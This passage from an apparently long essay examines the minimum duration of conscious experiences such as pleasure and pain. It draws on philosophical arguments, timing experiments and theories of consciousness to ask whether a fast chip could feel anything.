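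Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, goes further and compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim has written a remarkable first novel and is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up everyone's attention for a month, so Jim doesn't become famous. According to Dennett, information in the brain likewise becomes conscious by winning influence over memory, speech and action, and consciousness is that influence rather than something further that causes it. He thinks the idea of something being conscious for a few milliseconds "with none of the normal aftermath" is as incoherent as that of someone being famous for a few minutes with none.

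If Dennett is right, consciousness can't be instantaneous, because having effects takes time. But the comparison doesn't set a minimum duration. It rules out the few milliseconds of activity because they have no aftermath. He says the activity must last long enough "to make the information available to a variety of processes". If information could spread that widely in a few milliseconds, the comparison would allow that activity to be conscious.

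Many people will think this leaves out what matters most about pain. Suppose a flame touches your duplicate's hand and the bomb goes off before the signal can affect anything else in the brain. Dennett has to say that the burn never hurt. That is easy enough to accept about the last few milliseconds of a life, but it would be harder if the aftermath took several seconds to arrive and the brain's pain areas were fully active all that time. Dennett would call this a mere potential for pain, like Jim's potential for fame. Someone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels will probably insist that the person was already suffering.

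### Could a basic experience take no time?

Builes and Impagnatiello keep the premise about the future but reject the minimum. On their view, Time-Slice Internalism, every basic experience occurs at an instant and depends only on the subject's physical state at that instant. A second of pain is then made up of instants of pain, as a line is made up of points. The proof does not apply, because no basic experience involves an earlier time.

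The view that experience has no minimum duration fits well with the idea that consciousness is fundamental. Particles have their mass and charge at each moment, and it would be odd if a basic property of the world needed, say, 173 milliseconds to exist. A dualist who accepted such a minimum would have to explain why it was not 172. Someone who thinks of experience as a brain process can answer that the process happens to take that long.

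The view also seems to have bizarre consequences. Suppose that while you are in pain, an exact duplicate of you exists for only an instant. Builes and Impagnatiello call this duplicate your Instant Twin, and their view seems to imply that it was in pain. Another duplicate, your Frozen Twin, is physically just like you at one moment of your pain and never changes. The view seems to imply that it is in pain forever, although it can't wince, pull its hand away or wish that the pain would stop.

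Builes and Impagnatiello answer that neither twin is possible. They reject the view, named after Hume, that any state of the world could be followed by any other, and hold instead that physical things have causal powers as part of their nature. A perfect duplicate of you would have all your powers, and those powers would make its brain carry on as yours does, so it could neither vanish by itself nor stay frozen. Even if it were in empty space, its surroundings would need a little time to affect its brain, so it would probably be in pain for at least a short while.

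They argue that anyone who accepts Phenomenal Internalism has to reject Hume anyway, even if avoiding two strange cases may seem too weak a reason to do so. Every plausible account of pain's physical basis mentions what that basis tends to cause, such as avoidance. Phenomenal Internalism requires these tendencies to be intrinsic, but on the Humean view they couldn't be, because two perfect duplicates could differ in what they tend to cause.

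The reply removes the twins and guarantees that nobody ever has a durationless pain by itself, but it doesn't make such a pain any easier to conceive. It does, however, help to explain how an instant could contain what matters about pain. A stretched spring pulls at every instant, although it takes time to contract, and a brain might similarly be disposed at an instant to pull the hand away. Dennett sharply disagrees. He denies that dispositions are enough, since Jim had every disposition that normally leads to fame and wasn't famous.

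Treanor argues against instantaneous experience by imagining a world that lasts one attosecond, the time light takes to travel the length of three hydrogen atoms, and that exactly copies an attosecond of ours. If people have experiences at every instant, the people in that world have them too. But an attosecond is too short for any neural process, so they would have experiences without neural processes. Treanor concludes that anyone who thinks neural processes are fundamental to experience should deny that people have experiences at every instant.

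Builes and Impagnatiello could say that such a world is impossible, because its causal powers would keep it going. But on their view, an experience must correspond to a state that a neural process passes through, so they can't say that it is identical to the process itself.

Builes and Impagnatiello admit that perhaps the strongest objection to their view comes from neuroscience. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and the processes that neuroscientists propose as the basis of consciousness last much longer. They reply that these proposals may be roughly right about longer experiences but miss the basic ones, much as Newton's theory of gravity is roughly right but not the final theory. They add that the evidence comes mostly from reports, and nobody can notice or report what happens to them in a microsecond. So we would expect experiments to find slow correlates of consciousness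 even if consciousness were instantaneous.

That is a fair point about the evidence, and it fits the trouble that reports caused in the masking experiments. But it only explains how instantaneous experiences could exist undetected. Builes and Impagnatiello don't identify any instantaneous brain state that might realize a pain. Many facts hold of a brain at an instant, such as the voltage across each cell's membrane and which channels are open, and together with the laws of physics they largely determine what the brain will do next. Pain might consist in some pattern of such facts. But there is currently no more reason to believe this than to believe that pain consists in what the pattern goes on to do, and somewhat less if physicalism is true.

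Anyone who thinks there is a minimum must therefore accept that whether someone is conscious now can depend partly on what happens next, at least at the start of a stretch of experience. This is a small problem for physicalists and a larger one for dualists, though dualists can appeal to Chappell's delayed pleasure.

### A thesis about one person

Minimal Positive Duration is a much more modest claim than the arguments about it suggest, because it concerns only the experiences that one particular human being will actually have. Builes and Impagnatiello point out that if you have a finite number of basic experiences in your life and each takes some time, the thesis is true, since the minimum length L can be the length of the shortest one. This doesn't show that a shorter experience is impossible, just as the height of the shortest person in a group doesn't show that nobody could be shorter.

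Even if someone proved that your minimum, L, is 100 milliseconds, your neighbour's could be 60, and you might have had a 40-millisecond experience if you had taken a certain drug.

The proof, by contrast, would apply to any subject, human or not, that began to be conscious at some time and whose basic experiences all lasted at least some fixed length. A chip can't have been conscious forever, so if it is conscious at all, either its basic experiences have no minimum length or its consciousness can depend on what happens later. If Builes and Impagnatiello are right about instants, the chip's speed can't prevent it from being conscious, since no period is too short to contain a basic experience. It would still have to be in the right physical state, with the right causal powers, and their argument doesn't show whether silicon can have those.

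## Does feeling pleasure take longer than seeing a flash?

Nearly all the timings so far come from flashes, lines, clicks and taps, which people neither enjoy nor mind much. An engineer who wants a chip to feel pleasure needs to know whether the same figures hold for pleasure, and they may not. People usually take pleasure in something, so the brain presumably has to identify a thing before it can enjoy it. Pleasure also seems to build up, as the comfort of a warm bath does. But far fewer researchers have timed pleasure than vision, and they have mostly measured how soon it starts rather than how short it can be.

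### Pleasure that outlasts the picture

In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) had 21 people report their pleasure continuously by spreading two fingers on a tablet, wider for more pleasure. An app recorded the spread once a second. The participants looked at pictures they had chosen themselves as "movingly beautiful", pleasant stock photographs and IKEA furniture, and also sucked hard candy. Each picture or candy lasted 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds, and the ratings continued until 90 seconds had passed.

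The ratings always followed roughly the same curve. They rose toward a plateau with a time constant of about 2.5 seconds, covering about two thirds of the distance in that time. They stayed at the plateau while the picture was up, then fell with a time constant of about 70 seconds. The height of the plateau depended on the picture, but hardly at all on how long people looked at it.

The rise is five times as long as even Libet's half second, but some of it is probably the time people need to judge their own pleasure and move their fingers. In a pretest, three people used the app to track random numbers that changed every three seconds. They were typically off by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, even though a number on a screen is easier to read than one's own pleasure. The app also took only one reading a second, so it could easily have missed a fast rise.

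Even if pleasure does grow this slowly, the curve describes how strong it is and doesn't give a minimum time for feeling any. A tenth of a second after the picture appears, the fitted curve has risen about 4% of the way to its plateau. People might feel faint pleasure at that point or none until later, and the ratings are too coarse to tell which.

When a picture was shown for one second, pleasure ratings peaked after it had gone, and Brielmann and colleagues suppose that people were still contemplating it. As with the one-millisecond flash, a short stimulus caused a much longer experience, so the result doesn't show that brief pleasures are as strong as long ones.

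Experiments with pictures shown for less than a second give mixed results, according to a review by Brielmann and colleagues. In one, people liked pictures more as the exposure grew from 100 to 400 milliseconds. In another with the same exposures, people rated the pictures more positively when they saw them for longer, but did not report feeling better. A third recorded activity in the muscle people use to smile. The muscle was more active when abstract patterns were shown for 400 milliseconds than for 47, but exposure time made no difference for faces.

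People can judge how attractive a face is after seeing it for 100 milliseconds. Luoto (2017), in *Beauty Requires Thought*, takes this as evidence that the appreciation of beauty is fast and needs little thinking. However, someone can judge a face attractive without enjoying the sight of it. The 100 milliseconds is also how long the face was shown, not how long the judgement took.

Some pleasures probably do need time because the thing being enjoyed takes time. In the experiments in *Emotions of subject and object affect beauty differently for images and music*, listeners who felt sad found long excerpts of songs more beautiful, but their own mood made no difference when the excerpts lasted two seconds. Pleasure in how a song develops can't be over before the song has developed, but this limit wouldn't apply to a simpler pleasure.

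### One burn, two pains

Pain is easier to time, because a laser can heat a spot of skin very quickly. The pulses in *C-fiber-related brain responses evoked by laser heat pulses applied to the back* lasted 7 or 14 milliseconds. A single pulse can hurt twice, because two kinds of nerve fibre respond to it. Aδ fibres carry signals at about 4 metres a second and produce a prick, while the thinner C fibres carry them at about 1 metre a second and produce a later, duller burn. In *Single and double pain responses to individually titrated ultra-short laser stimulation*, Sellgren Engskov, Troilius Rubin and Åkeson (2019) applied very short pulses to the soles of volunteers' feet, adjusting the energy for each person until the pain was mild. Of the 42 people whose data they analysed, 29 consistently felt an immediate pain and then another after an interval on the order of a second.

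In *Selective nociceptor activation in volunteers by infrared diode laser*, a 60-millisecond pulse to the finger caused a pricking pain, and the first large brain response peaked about 225 to 246 milliseconds after the pulse. In *Laser-Evoked Vertex Potentials Predict Defensive Motor Actions*, people took about 800 milliseconds to respond to a laser pinprick, including the time they needed to move. *Cortical Activation Changes during Repeated Laser Stimulation* reports an average reaction time of 1.33 seconds for warmth and heat pain carried by slow nerve fibres.

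All of these are latencies, and much of each is the time signals spend travelling. A C-fibre signal from the foot takes about a second just to get up the leg, a delay that a pain on a chip would not have. The two pains from one pulse start at different times because their signals travel along faster and slower nerve fibres, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much brain activity a pain requires.

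These experiments don't measure how short a pain can be, either. The volunteers rated how much it hurt or reacted when it started, but they didn't time its end the way Efron's observers timed the end of a flash. Such timings would be hard to interpret because the skin stays hot after the laser stops, and after a strong pulse it may take a minute to cool completely. So a 7-millisecond pulse heats the nerve endings for much longer than 7 milliseconds, just as the retina keeps responding after a spark.

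### Feelings from an electrode

Electrodes in the brain avoid the delays in the skin and nerves. Libet shortened his trains of pulses until patients no longer felt a tingle. Someone could do the same with a pleasant feeling, but nobody seems to have tried. Doctors use long trains in epilepsy patients because they mainly want to find out what each brain area does. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (2026), the trains lasted one to four seconds. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026) reports what 63 people felt when researchers stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus, for 2.5 seconds on average. If a patient feels something during a three-second train, the feeling might have needed all three seconds or only the first tenth of a second.

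Pleasure is also rare in these experiments. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman whose seizures began with bliss and a sense that time had slowed down. When doctors stimulated the front of her insula, she felt "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating". Fear is much more common, making up 84% of the emotional responses in one temporal lobe study cited in *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*. Even pain is hard to produce. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, only 60 of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients caused any. Very few patients would therefore be available for a study of the shortest train that produces pleasure.

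### More drink, but no better mood

*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) reports a well-known experiment on unfelt emotion in which 39 students classified faces as male or female. Just before each face, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for 16 milliseconds and was masked by the visible one. In a later test, students asked which of two faces had been flashed were right 51.6% of the time, about chance. After eight masked faces, the students received a jug of lemon-lime Kool-Aid and drank as much as they liked.

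Thirsty students poured about 79 millilitres after happy faces and 37 after angry ones. Of that, they drank about 46 and 12 millilitres respectively. These figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation thirstier than average. The faces did not reliably affect how much students who weren't thirsty poured or drank. They also did not affect anyone's ratings of how pleasant they felt "right now", even when students gave the ratings before drinking.

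In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight away would pay about 38 cents a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted to drink more after happy faces, but they didn't find the drink any more delicious, and a 20-item mood questionnaire showed no reliable change.

The psychologists who ran the experiment think that the happy faces triggered an unconscious "liking". Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that the brain can react to something as good, and that the reaction can change what a person does, without the person feeling anything. This claim is stronger than saying that people can be unaware of what pleased them, because it implies that some of the processes involved in pleasure can occur when no pleasure is felt.

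Perhaps the students did feel something, but too weakly or briefly to report it. Winkielman and colleagues accept that they might have missed a change in mood, but think it unlikely because the reaction was strong enough to double how much thirsty students poured. This reply isn't very strong, because hardly anyone cares how much Kool-Aid they pour, so a slight feeling could easily change the amount, particularly in someone who is thirsty. The mood ratings were also badly suited to detecting a brief pleasure. If each smile caused a pleasure that lasted a tenth of a second, it was over before anyone asked the students how they felt. This would be another Orwellian explanation, in which the students felt a small pleasure and then forgot it, as with the disc.

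Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, also consider whether the faces changed how good the drink consciously seemed without changing people's feelings about themselves. They point out that people rated the drink more favourably after happy faces. In the 2005 study, however, only the price and the wish for more went up. If the drink had seemed nicer, the students should have called it more delicious. That they didn't is also a problem for unconscious "liking", since finding a drink delicious is most of what liking it usually means. The change looks more like wanting. Zhang and Winkielman mention that a cue for a drug can draw an addict towards it without giving any pleasure.

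The evidence is thin on either reading. The groups were small, and the effect did not appear when the same students repeated the procedure with the opposite expressions. A 2018 follow-up, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, found that emotional faces changed how much people consumed, with no significant difference between visible faces and faces flashed too briefly to see. Zhang and Winkielman say that strong claims about unconscious emotion still need careful replication. They also describe better-controlled cases in which researchers stimulated the amygdala directly. Eight people responded with bodily signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat, but only one of them reported fear.

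An engineer might copy onto a chip the process that makes people come back for more of something. If unconscious "liking" exists, that process can have its usual effects in a human brain without any pleasure, so the copy might feel nothing at any speed. If the students felt brief pleasures but failed to report them, a missing report is poor evidence that a brief process feels like nothing. The experiment doesn't show how fast the engineer can run the process, because 16 milliseconds is only how long the faces were shown. Their effect on the price students put on a drink lasted long enough for the students to taste and rate it, but was gone by the time other students had filled in a mood questionnaire.

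### Is a pleasure complete at every moment?

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts pleasure with building a temple. Fluting a column is one part of the work, which is complete only when the temple is finished. Seeing is complete at any moment, because it needs nothing later to finish it. Aristotle thinks pleasure is like seeing, so a pleasure doesn't become more complete by lasting longer. He concludes that a person can be pleased in a moment, although movement always takes time.

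If Aristotle is right, a single state that lasts a microsecond could be a whole pleasure. But he also holds that pleasure arises only with some activity, such as looking, listening or thinking, and completes it as the bloom of youth completes people in their prime. He would probably have found a chip that produced pleasure without any such activity stranger than one that produced it very quickly.

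The ratings in Brielmann and colleagues' experiment fit Aristotle's view, since the plateau was no higher after 30 seconds than after 1, but they hardly test it. As Treanor's comparison with running suggested, a steady feeling may still be a process that needs time. A violinist's A, at 440 vibrations a second, sounds the same throughout, but a thousandth of a second of it is too short to have a pitch. Pleasure could likewise feel uniform and still consist of something that has to repeat.

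On a rival view, a feeling is a pleasure partly because we are inclined to continue it. Immanuel Kant defined pleasure roughly as awareness of a state's tendency to keep us in it. Psychologists rely on a similar idea when they measure how much people want to see a picture by how often they will press a key to keep it on the screen. The Kool-Aid experiment suggests that such an inclination isn't enough for a felt pleasure, but it could still be necessary.

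Acting on an inclination to prolong a state takes time, because the state has to continue into a later moment. It is less clear that having the inclination takes time. A person can presumably be inclined to stay in a bath at the moment a ringing phone ends it. If having the inclination is enough for pleasure, this view agrees with Aristotle that a very brief state could be a pleasure. If the state must actually help to keep itself going, a brief state that ends before it has affected anything is at most the start of a pleasure.

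Even if an inclination to continue is enough for pleasure, the pleasure cycle on the chip may not have one. The bather would have stayed if the phone hadn't rung, but the cycle ends after a microsecond because the engineer designed it to, and it need not have any tendency to continue. The engineer could add a feedback loop that would keep the state going until a separate clock cut it off. If the state then had to help sustain itself, the signal would have to go round the loop at least once, which could take much less than a microsecond on fast hardware.

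## What do theories of consciousness imply about time scale?

Several leading theories of consciousness require some kind of loop for every experience, not only for pleasure. Most also include figures in milliseconds, because their proponents developed the theories from recordings of human brains. Those figures may be part of the condition for experience, or they may only describe how long human brains take to meet it, and the difference matters for the microsecond chip. One simple check is to imagine a system that meets a theory's condition and ask whether it would still meet the condition if every part ran a thousand times faster.

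### Broadcasts, feedback and thoughts about feelings

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that many specialised processes run in the brain without consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes at once, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and act on it. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version of the theory, in which widely connected neurons excite one another until their activity sustains itself. They call this "ignition", and the late surge in Del Cul and colleagues' experiment is a typical example.

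In a passage that Kent and Wittmann quote, Dehaene and Changeux say the process may take "200 ms, 300 ms, or even more". They add that the stream of consciousness may be a series of "slow, global, and transiently stable cortical states". Because the figure is so loose, it looks like a measurement of how long the process takes in the cortex rather than a limit on how fast it can run. How long a state must last to be stable depends on the speed of the signals that sustain it. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross the workspace, it can cross twenty times during a state that lasts 200 milliseconds. On hardware a thousand times faster, twenty crossings would take 0.2 milliseconds, and the broadcast would be just as global and stable.

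Dehaene's writing about machines supports this. In 2017 he, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed that a machine would behave as if it were conscious if it could make information globally available and monitor its own processing. Neither requirement includes a duration. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes them as arguing that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* also suggests that engineers could build the necessary mechanisms, which select information and pass it on, into conventional systems.

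When someone looks at a picture, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain. In recurrent processing theory, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposes that this sweep is unconscious however far it gets, and that conscious seeing begins when higher areas send signals back and the areas start to influence each other. If the signals were a thousand times faster, the 50-millisecond round trip that Potter and colleagues tested would take 50 microseconds and would still meet the theory's condition.

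Whether a chip could meet Lamme's condition depends on what counts as feedback. According to *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, the philosopher Ned Block groups recurrent processing with the biological theories, which identify consciousness with particular biological states of the brain. On that reading, a chip would not be conscious at any speed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes another reading, which requires physical parts that determine each other's states "in real time". This excludes a program that merely calculates what each part would do to the others, but it sets no minimum duration. Two circuits that drive each other within nanoseconds would satisfy the requirement.

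The best argument here for a biological speed limit is Lamme's suggestion that feedback matters because it changes the strength of synapses. In the brain, this change involves receptors that stay open for tens of milliseconds or longer. But a chip could change the strength of its connections faster, unless the theory requires the receptors themselves, in which case it rules out a conscious chip at any speed.

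According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious because of a second state about it. In David Rosenthal's version, a pain is conscious only if the person also has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that they are in pain. Rosenthal doesn't say how long the thought must last, and speeding up both states a thousandfold would not change the relation between them.

The higher-order view affects which process one should time. Suppose the activity that registers a pleasure lasts 10 milliseconds and the thought about it lasts 200. Rosenthal holds that what an experience is like depends on the thought, even if the thought misdescribes its target or has no target at all, so the experience would presumably last 200 milliseconds. His view also answers Dennett and Kinsbourne about the masked disc, since there is a fact about whether a thought about the disc ever occurred. If an engineer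 copied only the 10 milliseconds of pleasure activity onto a chip, the resulting state would be unconscious on this view. Making it conscious would require a monitoring circuit, which would add a few operations to each cycle.

### The grain with the most causal power

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, has an explicit rule about time. Tononi identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. To measure this power, one tabulates the probability of each possible next state for every state the system could be in, then cuts the system at its weakest point and calculates how much of its influence on itself the cut destroys. This amount is the system's integrated information, written φ. If some cut destroys nothing, the system is just a collection of parts and has no experience of its own.

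Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that each human experience takes up "say a hundred milliseconds or so", and that nobody has a microsecond or hour-long experience running alongside it. They treat both claims as evident from experience itself, but the second is hard to accept on that basis, because nobody could notice a microsecond experience. Later versions of their theory don't rely on introspection to find the right length. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) says that the units of a system might update over minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds, and that the real time scale is the one that gives the whole system the most integrated information.

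Neurons may influence one another most at an intermediate time grain, perhaps tens of milliseconds, even though the finest grain leaves nothing out. Whether a neuron fires in the next millisecond is mostly chance, whatever its neighbours are doing now. Over 30 milliseconds, the neighbours' influence adds up and the neuron becomes fairly predictable. Over ten seconds, so much else happens that the neighbours' present state hardly matters.

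If every part of the brain ran a thousand times faster, a 30-microsecond step would have the same table of probabilities that a 30-millisecond step has now. Integrated information theory calculates φ from this table alone, so φ would be the same and so would the experience. Time matters for the theory only because the probabilities depend on the step's length.

A real chip differs from a speeded-up brain, though, and its best grain may not be the one the engineer had in mind. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that several small units can count as one larger unit, which may update over several of their steps, but only if this description gives a higher φ than the finer one. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) compares the two descriptions for a pair of noisy units that each roughly compute "and".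 With the current version of φ, describing the pair as one unit sometimes gives a higher value than describing it as two and sometimes a lower one, depending on how reliable the units are.

That example groups units in space, but reliability should also matter for grouping steps in time. Grouping helps when it averages out noise, and transistors are far less noisy than neurons, so it may help less on a chip. Suppose the engineer copies the organisation of a pleasant experience at a grain of one microsecond, but the chip has the most causal power over itself at one nanosecond. According to the theory, the chip's only experience would then depend on its nanosecond states, and it might not be pleasant.

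Someone who thinks consciousness depends on organisation but rejects φ also has to choose a grain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that two systems with the same intrinsic organisation at a given grain share whatever properties matter for consciousness, but it leaves open which grain is the right one. Integrated information theory gives a way to determine the grain, but Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate it for a brain. The figure of 100 milliseconds comes from psychology and phenomenology, and the theory's formula might give a very different one.

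### Thirty milliseconds that feel like two hundred

In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) try to show that hearing a D follow a C can fit into a single state of a few tens of milliseconds, even though it seems to take longer. They model a row of seven units, each of which is on or off for about 30 milliseconds at a time. The model is an illustration, because nobody knows which parts of the brain support the experience of time, but they suggest looking in the auditory cortex.

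A sound first switches on g, the unit at one end of the row. An input line with built-in delays then switches on f, then e, and so on down the row. At any moment the row holds a trace of the last seven periods, or about 210 milliseconds. If only g and d are on, one note is sounding now and another sounded about 90 milliseconds earlier.

A trace alone is not an experience of one note following another. Comolatti and colleagues get the order from the connections between the units. Each unit has a strong link to its neighbour on one side (a weight of 0.6) and a weak link to its neighbour on the other (0.1). When they calculate what can be inferred from each group of units about the row's previous and next states, the causes lie nearer the "now" end and the effects nearer the other. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 have some causal power that their parts lack. Comolatti and colleagues identify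 the groups of adjacent units, which overlap and nest inside one another, with the moments of the experienced present. They think the flow of time consists in each moment pointing towards the past.

On this account, how long a moment feels depends on how many of the shortest moments it contains. The structure determines that number, so it would be the same if the state lasted 30 microseconds. As they put it, "time is a structure, not a process". A chip with very short states could therefore have an experience that seems as long as one of ours. The theory separates felt duration from objective duration even more sharply than Herzog and colleagues do with their labels. It predicts that a longer row of units would produce a longer felt present while the state itself still lasted 30 milliseconds.

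The account also resembles an earlier reply to the proof that nobody's consciousness could have begun. Comolatti and colleagues say that each state reaches back about 30 milliseconds from the present, and that in principle a new, nearly identical state forms at every tick of physical time. Some experience is therefore always just ending, as that reply requires.

The evidence for 30 milliseconds is weak. Comolatti and colleagues take it from experiments on flicker and on judging which of two events came first, which give figures from 10 to 60 milliseconds. Like the thresholds for clicks and taps, these figures may not be the length of an experience. A simple pleasure also doesn't need the row of units. Comolatti and colleagues think that flow is common but not essential to experience, and they cite reports of meditation in which it is absent. A pleasure without flow would still have to be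 a state with high φ, at a grain set by the hardware.

### The same speed, with and without experience

An ordinary computer fails the theory's test for consciousness whatever its speed. Tononi and Koch claim that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while it faithfully simulated a human brain. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) did the calculation for pairs of small systems made of simple on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated the other. According to the theory, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the computer was simulating.

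*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a physical computer would probably break up into many parts with little causal structure, whatever software it runs. Running the program faster wouldn't change this, because the wiring stays the same. But a silicon brain whose parts acted on each other roughly as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether existing computers have some experience because of their physical structure. An engineer who accepts integrated information theory and wants to build a conscious machine should therefore work on physical feedback in the circuits before clock speed.

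Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticises this verdict on computers using versions of a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond in the same way. The person goes on behaving and talking as before. If the replacements are digital and integrated information theory is right, the person's experience must at some stage disappear or shrink to almost nothing, while they sincerely insist that it is as vivid as ever.

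Adrien Doerig and colleagues make a related objection, the "unfolding argument". In principle, any network with feedback can be unfolded, by adding layers, into one without feedback that gives the same output for every input. The theory allows experience in the first network and rules it out in the second, though no behavioural test could distinguish them. Kent and Wittmann note that the networks differ in layout, not timing, since both can receive an input at one time and deliver the output at the same later time.

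These objections are strong if behaviour and reports are our only evidence of consciousness. Tononi replies that consciousness does not consist in behaviour. Whoever is right, an engineer can't easily keep the theory's convenient rule about time while rejecting its conclusion about computers, because both come from the same calculation.

### Which activity lasted as long as the picture?

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the Cogitate Consortium, which includes supporters of each theory and neutral researchers. They agreed on the predictions in advance, and the neutral teams ran the experiments. The timing prediction concerned what the brain does while someone keeps seeing the same thing.

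The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to press a button when a particular target appeared. Researchers recorded brain activity with a scanner in some participants and magnetic sensors in others. In 34 epilepsy patients, they used electrodes already implanted inside the skull for medical reasons, which gave the clearest evidence about timing.

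Supporters of integrated information theory expect experience to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. They predicted that activity there would carry the content of the experience for as long as a picture was visible. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a short burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, and another when it disappeared. In between, the brain would store the content without sustained activity. The experience could still be continuous, lasting from one burst to the next.

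Activity recorded by electrodes at the back of the cortex distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture was shown. But only 25 of the 657 electrodes there recorded activity whose duration tracked the picture's, and about half of those were in areas that responded to any picture. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, eight stayed active as predicted. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face stayed in view for up to a second longer. The result still met the criteria agreed in advance for the timing prediction.

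Integrated information theory did worse on a related prediction. The theory holds that experience depends on how areas influence each other, so it predicts that areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronised in a fast rhythm for as long as the picture is visible. The main test found synchrony only in slower rhythms, and it lasted less than 0.75 seconds. The patients had few electrodes in the early visual areas, so the experiment might have missed sustained fast synchrony, but Ferrante and colleagues regard this result as the most direct challenge to the theory.

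The prefrontal cortex responded when pictures appeared, and for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds its activity indicated whether the picture was a face or an object, with about 70% accuracy. However, none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pair of bursts. A looser analysis found one electrode that did, but both bursts came too early. The same method found pairs of bursts in ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly over visual areas, so the method was able to detect them. The prefrontal result is a serious problem for the workspace account, because the disappearance of the picture plainly changes what someone sees. A defender could say that participants who were looking for a particular face barely registered its disappearance, but then a clear change in the middle of an otherwise empty screen never reached the workspace.

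The experiment provides little evidence about how brief an experience can be, because every picture lasted at least half a second and participants didn't report how long they saw it. Brain activity that lasts as long as a picture may only reflect the light reaching the eyes, particularly in the early visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the theories' predictions, not to find the basis of consciousness. That is fair, but it leaves the question of duration unanswered. Answering it would require changing how long people consciously see a picture without changing how long it is displayed.

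If, as workspace theorists predicted, two short bursts of activity can mark the start and end of a second and a half of continuous seeing, then silently stored information must sustain most of that experience. Taken literally, this would let an engineer trigger a pleasure on the chip once and then prolong it by holding the result in memory. But the second burst was absent, which makes the idea harder to believe, at least in the form the theorists proposed.

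Ferrante and colleagues separate the mathematical or computational core of each theory from the biology its supporters have proposed for it, and say they could directly test only the biology. They warn that theorists could revise the biology and keep the core. The window of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds is part of the biology, which confirms that it doesn't define the condition for consciousness. But the condition itself belongs to the core, so it remains almost untested. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for another test, in monkeys and mice.

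### Slow rhythms and electromagnetic fields

Time has a larger role in Georg Northoff's temporo-spatial theory, in which consciousness depends on how the brain's spontaneous activity is organised across many time scales, with fast rhythms nested inside slow ones. Kent and Wittmann list oscillations in the theory that range from one cycle a second to one every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. People can dream during a short nap, so an experience doesn't have to contain a full cycle of the slowest oscillations. These must form a background against which shorter experiences occur.

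Even this theory may not set a minimum in seconds. The background Northoff describes is "scale-free", which means roughly that it looks the same whether one examines a second of it or an hour. The power of a rhythm of frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*^β, where β is a constant. If every rhythm becomes a thousand times faster, the whole curve shifts, but β doesn't change and the rhythms remain nested.

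But Northoff also thinks the brain has to align its activity with the rhythms of the body and the surroundings. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would fall out of sync with the heartbeat and with other people's speech. If experience requires this alignment, it depends on the brain's speed relative to its body and surroundings, not on a fixed number of seconds. A chip that runs one isolated microsecond cycle would not meet this condition, because it has no body to align with and no slow background activity.

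Other theorists identify consciousness with the electromagnetic field that neurons produce when they fire. Pockett, who disputed Libet's half second, holds this view, as does the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden. McFadden argues that the field can combine information across space at a single moment, whereas a computer combines it step by step. A computer could run a perfect simulation of someone's brain without producing anything like the right field, and on these theories running it faster wouldn't make it conscious.

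If an engineer reproduced the brain's electromagnetic field and ran it a thousand times faster, a rhythm of 40 cycles a second would become one of 40,000. Electromagnetic waves at that frequency are about 7.5 kilometres long, far larger than a head, so in principle the field could keep much the same shape at each stage of the cycle. If it ran 25,000 times faster still, the waves would be about 30 centimetres long and the field could no longer keep that shape. Whether the experience would be the same at 40,000 cycles a second depends on whether it consists only in the field's shape or also in its frequency. Field theorists have mostly discussed brains, where this question doesn't arise.

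### A time that depends on mass

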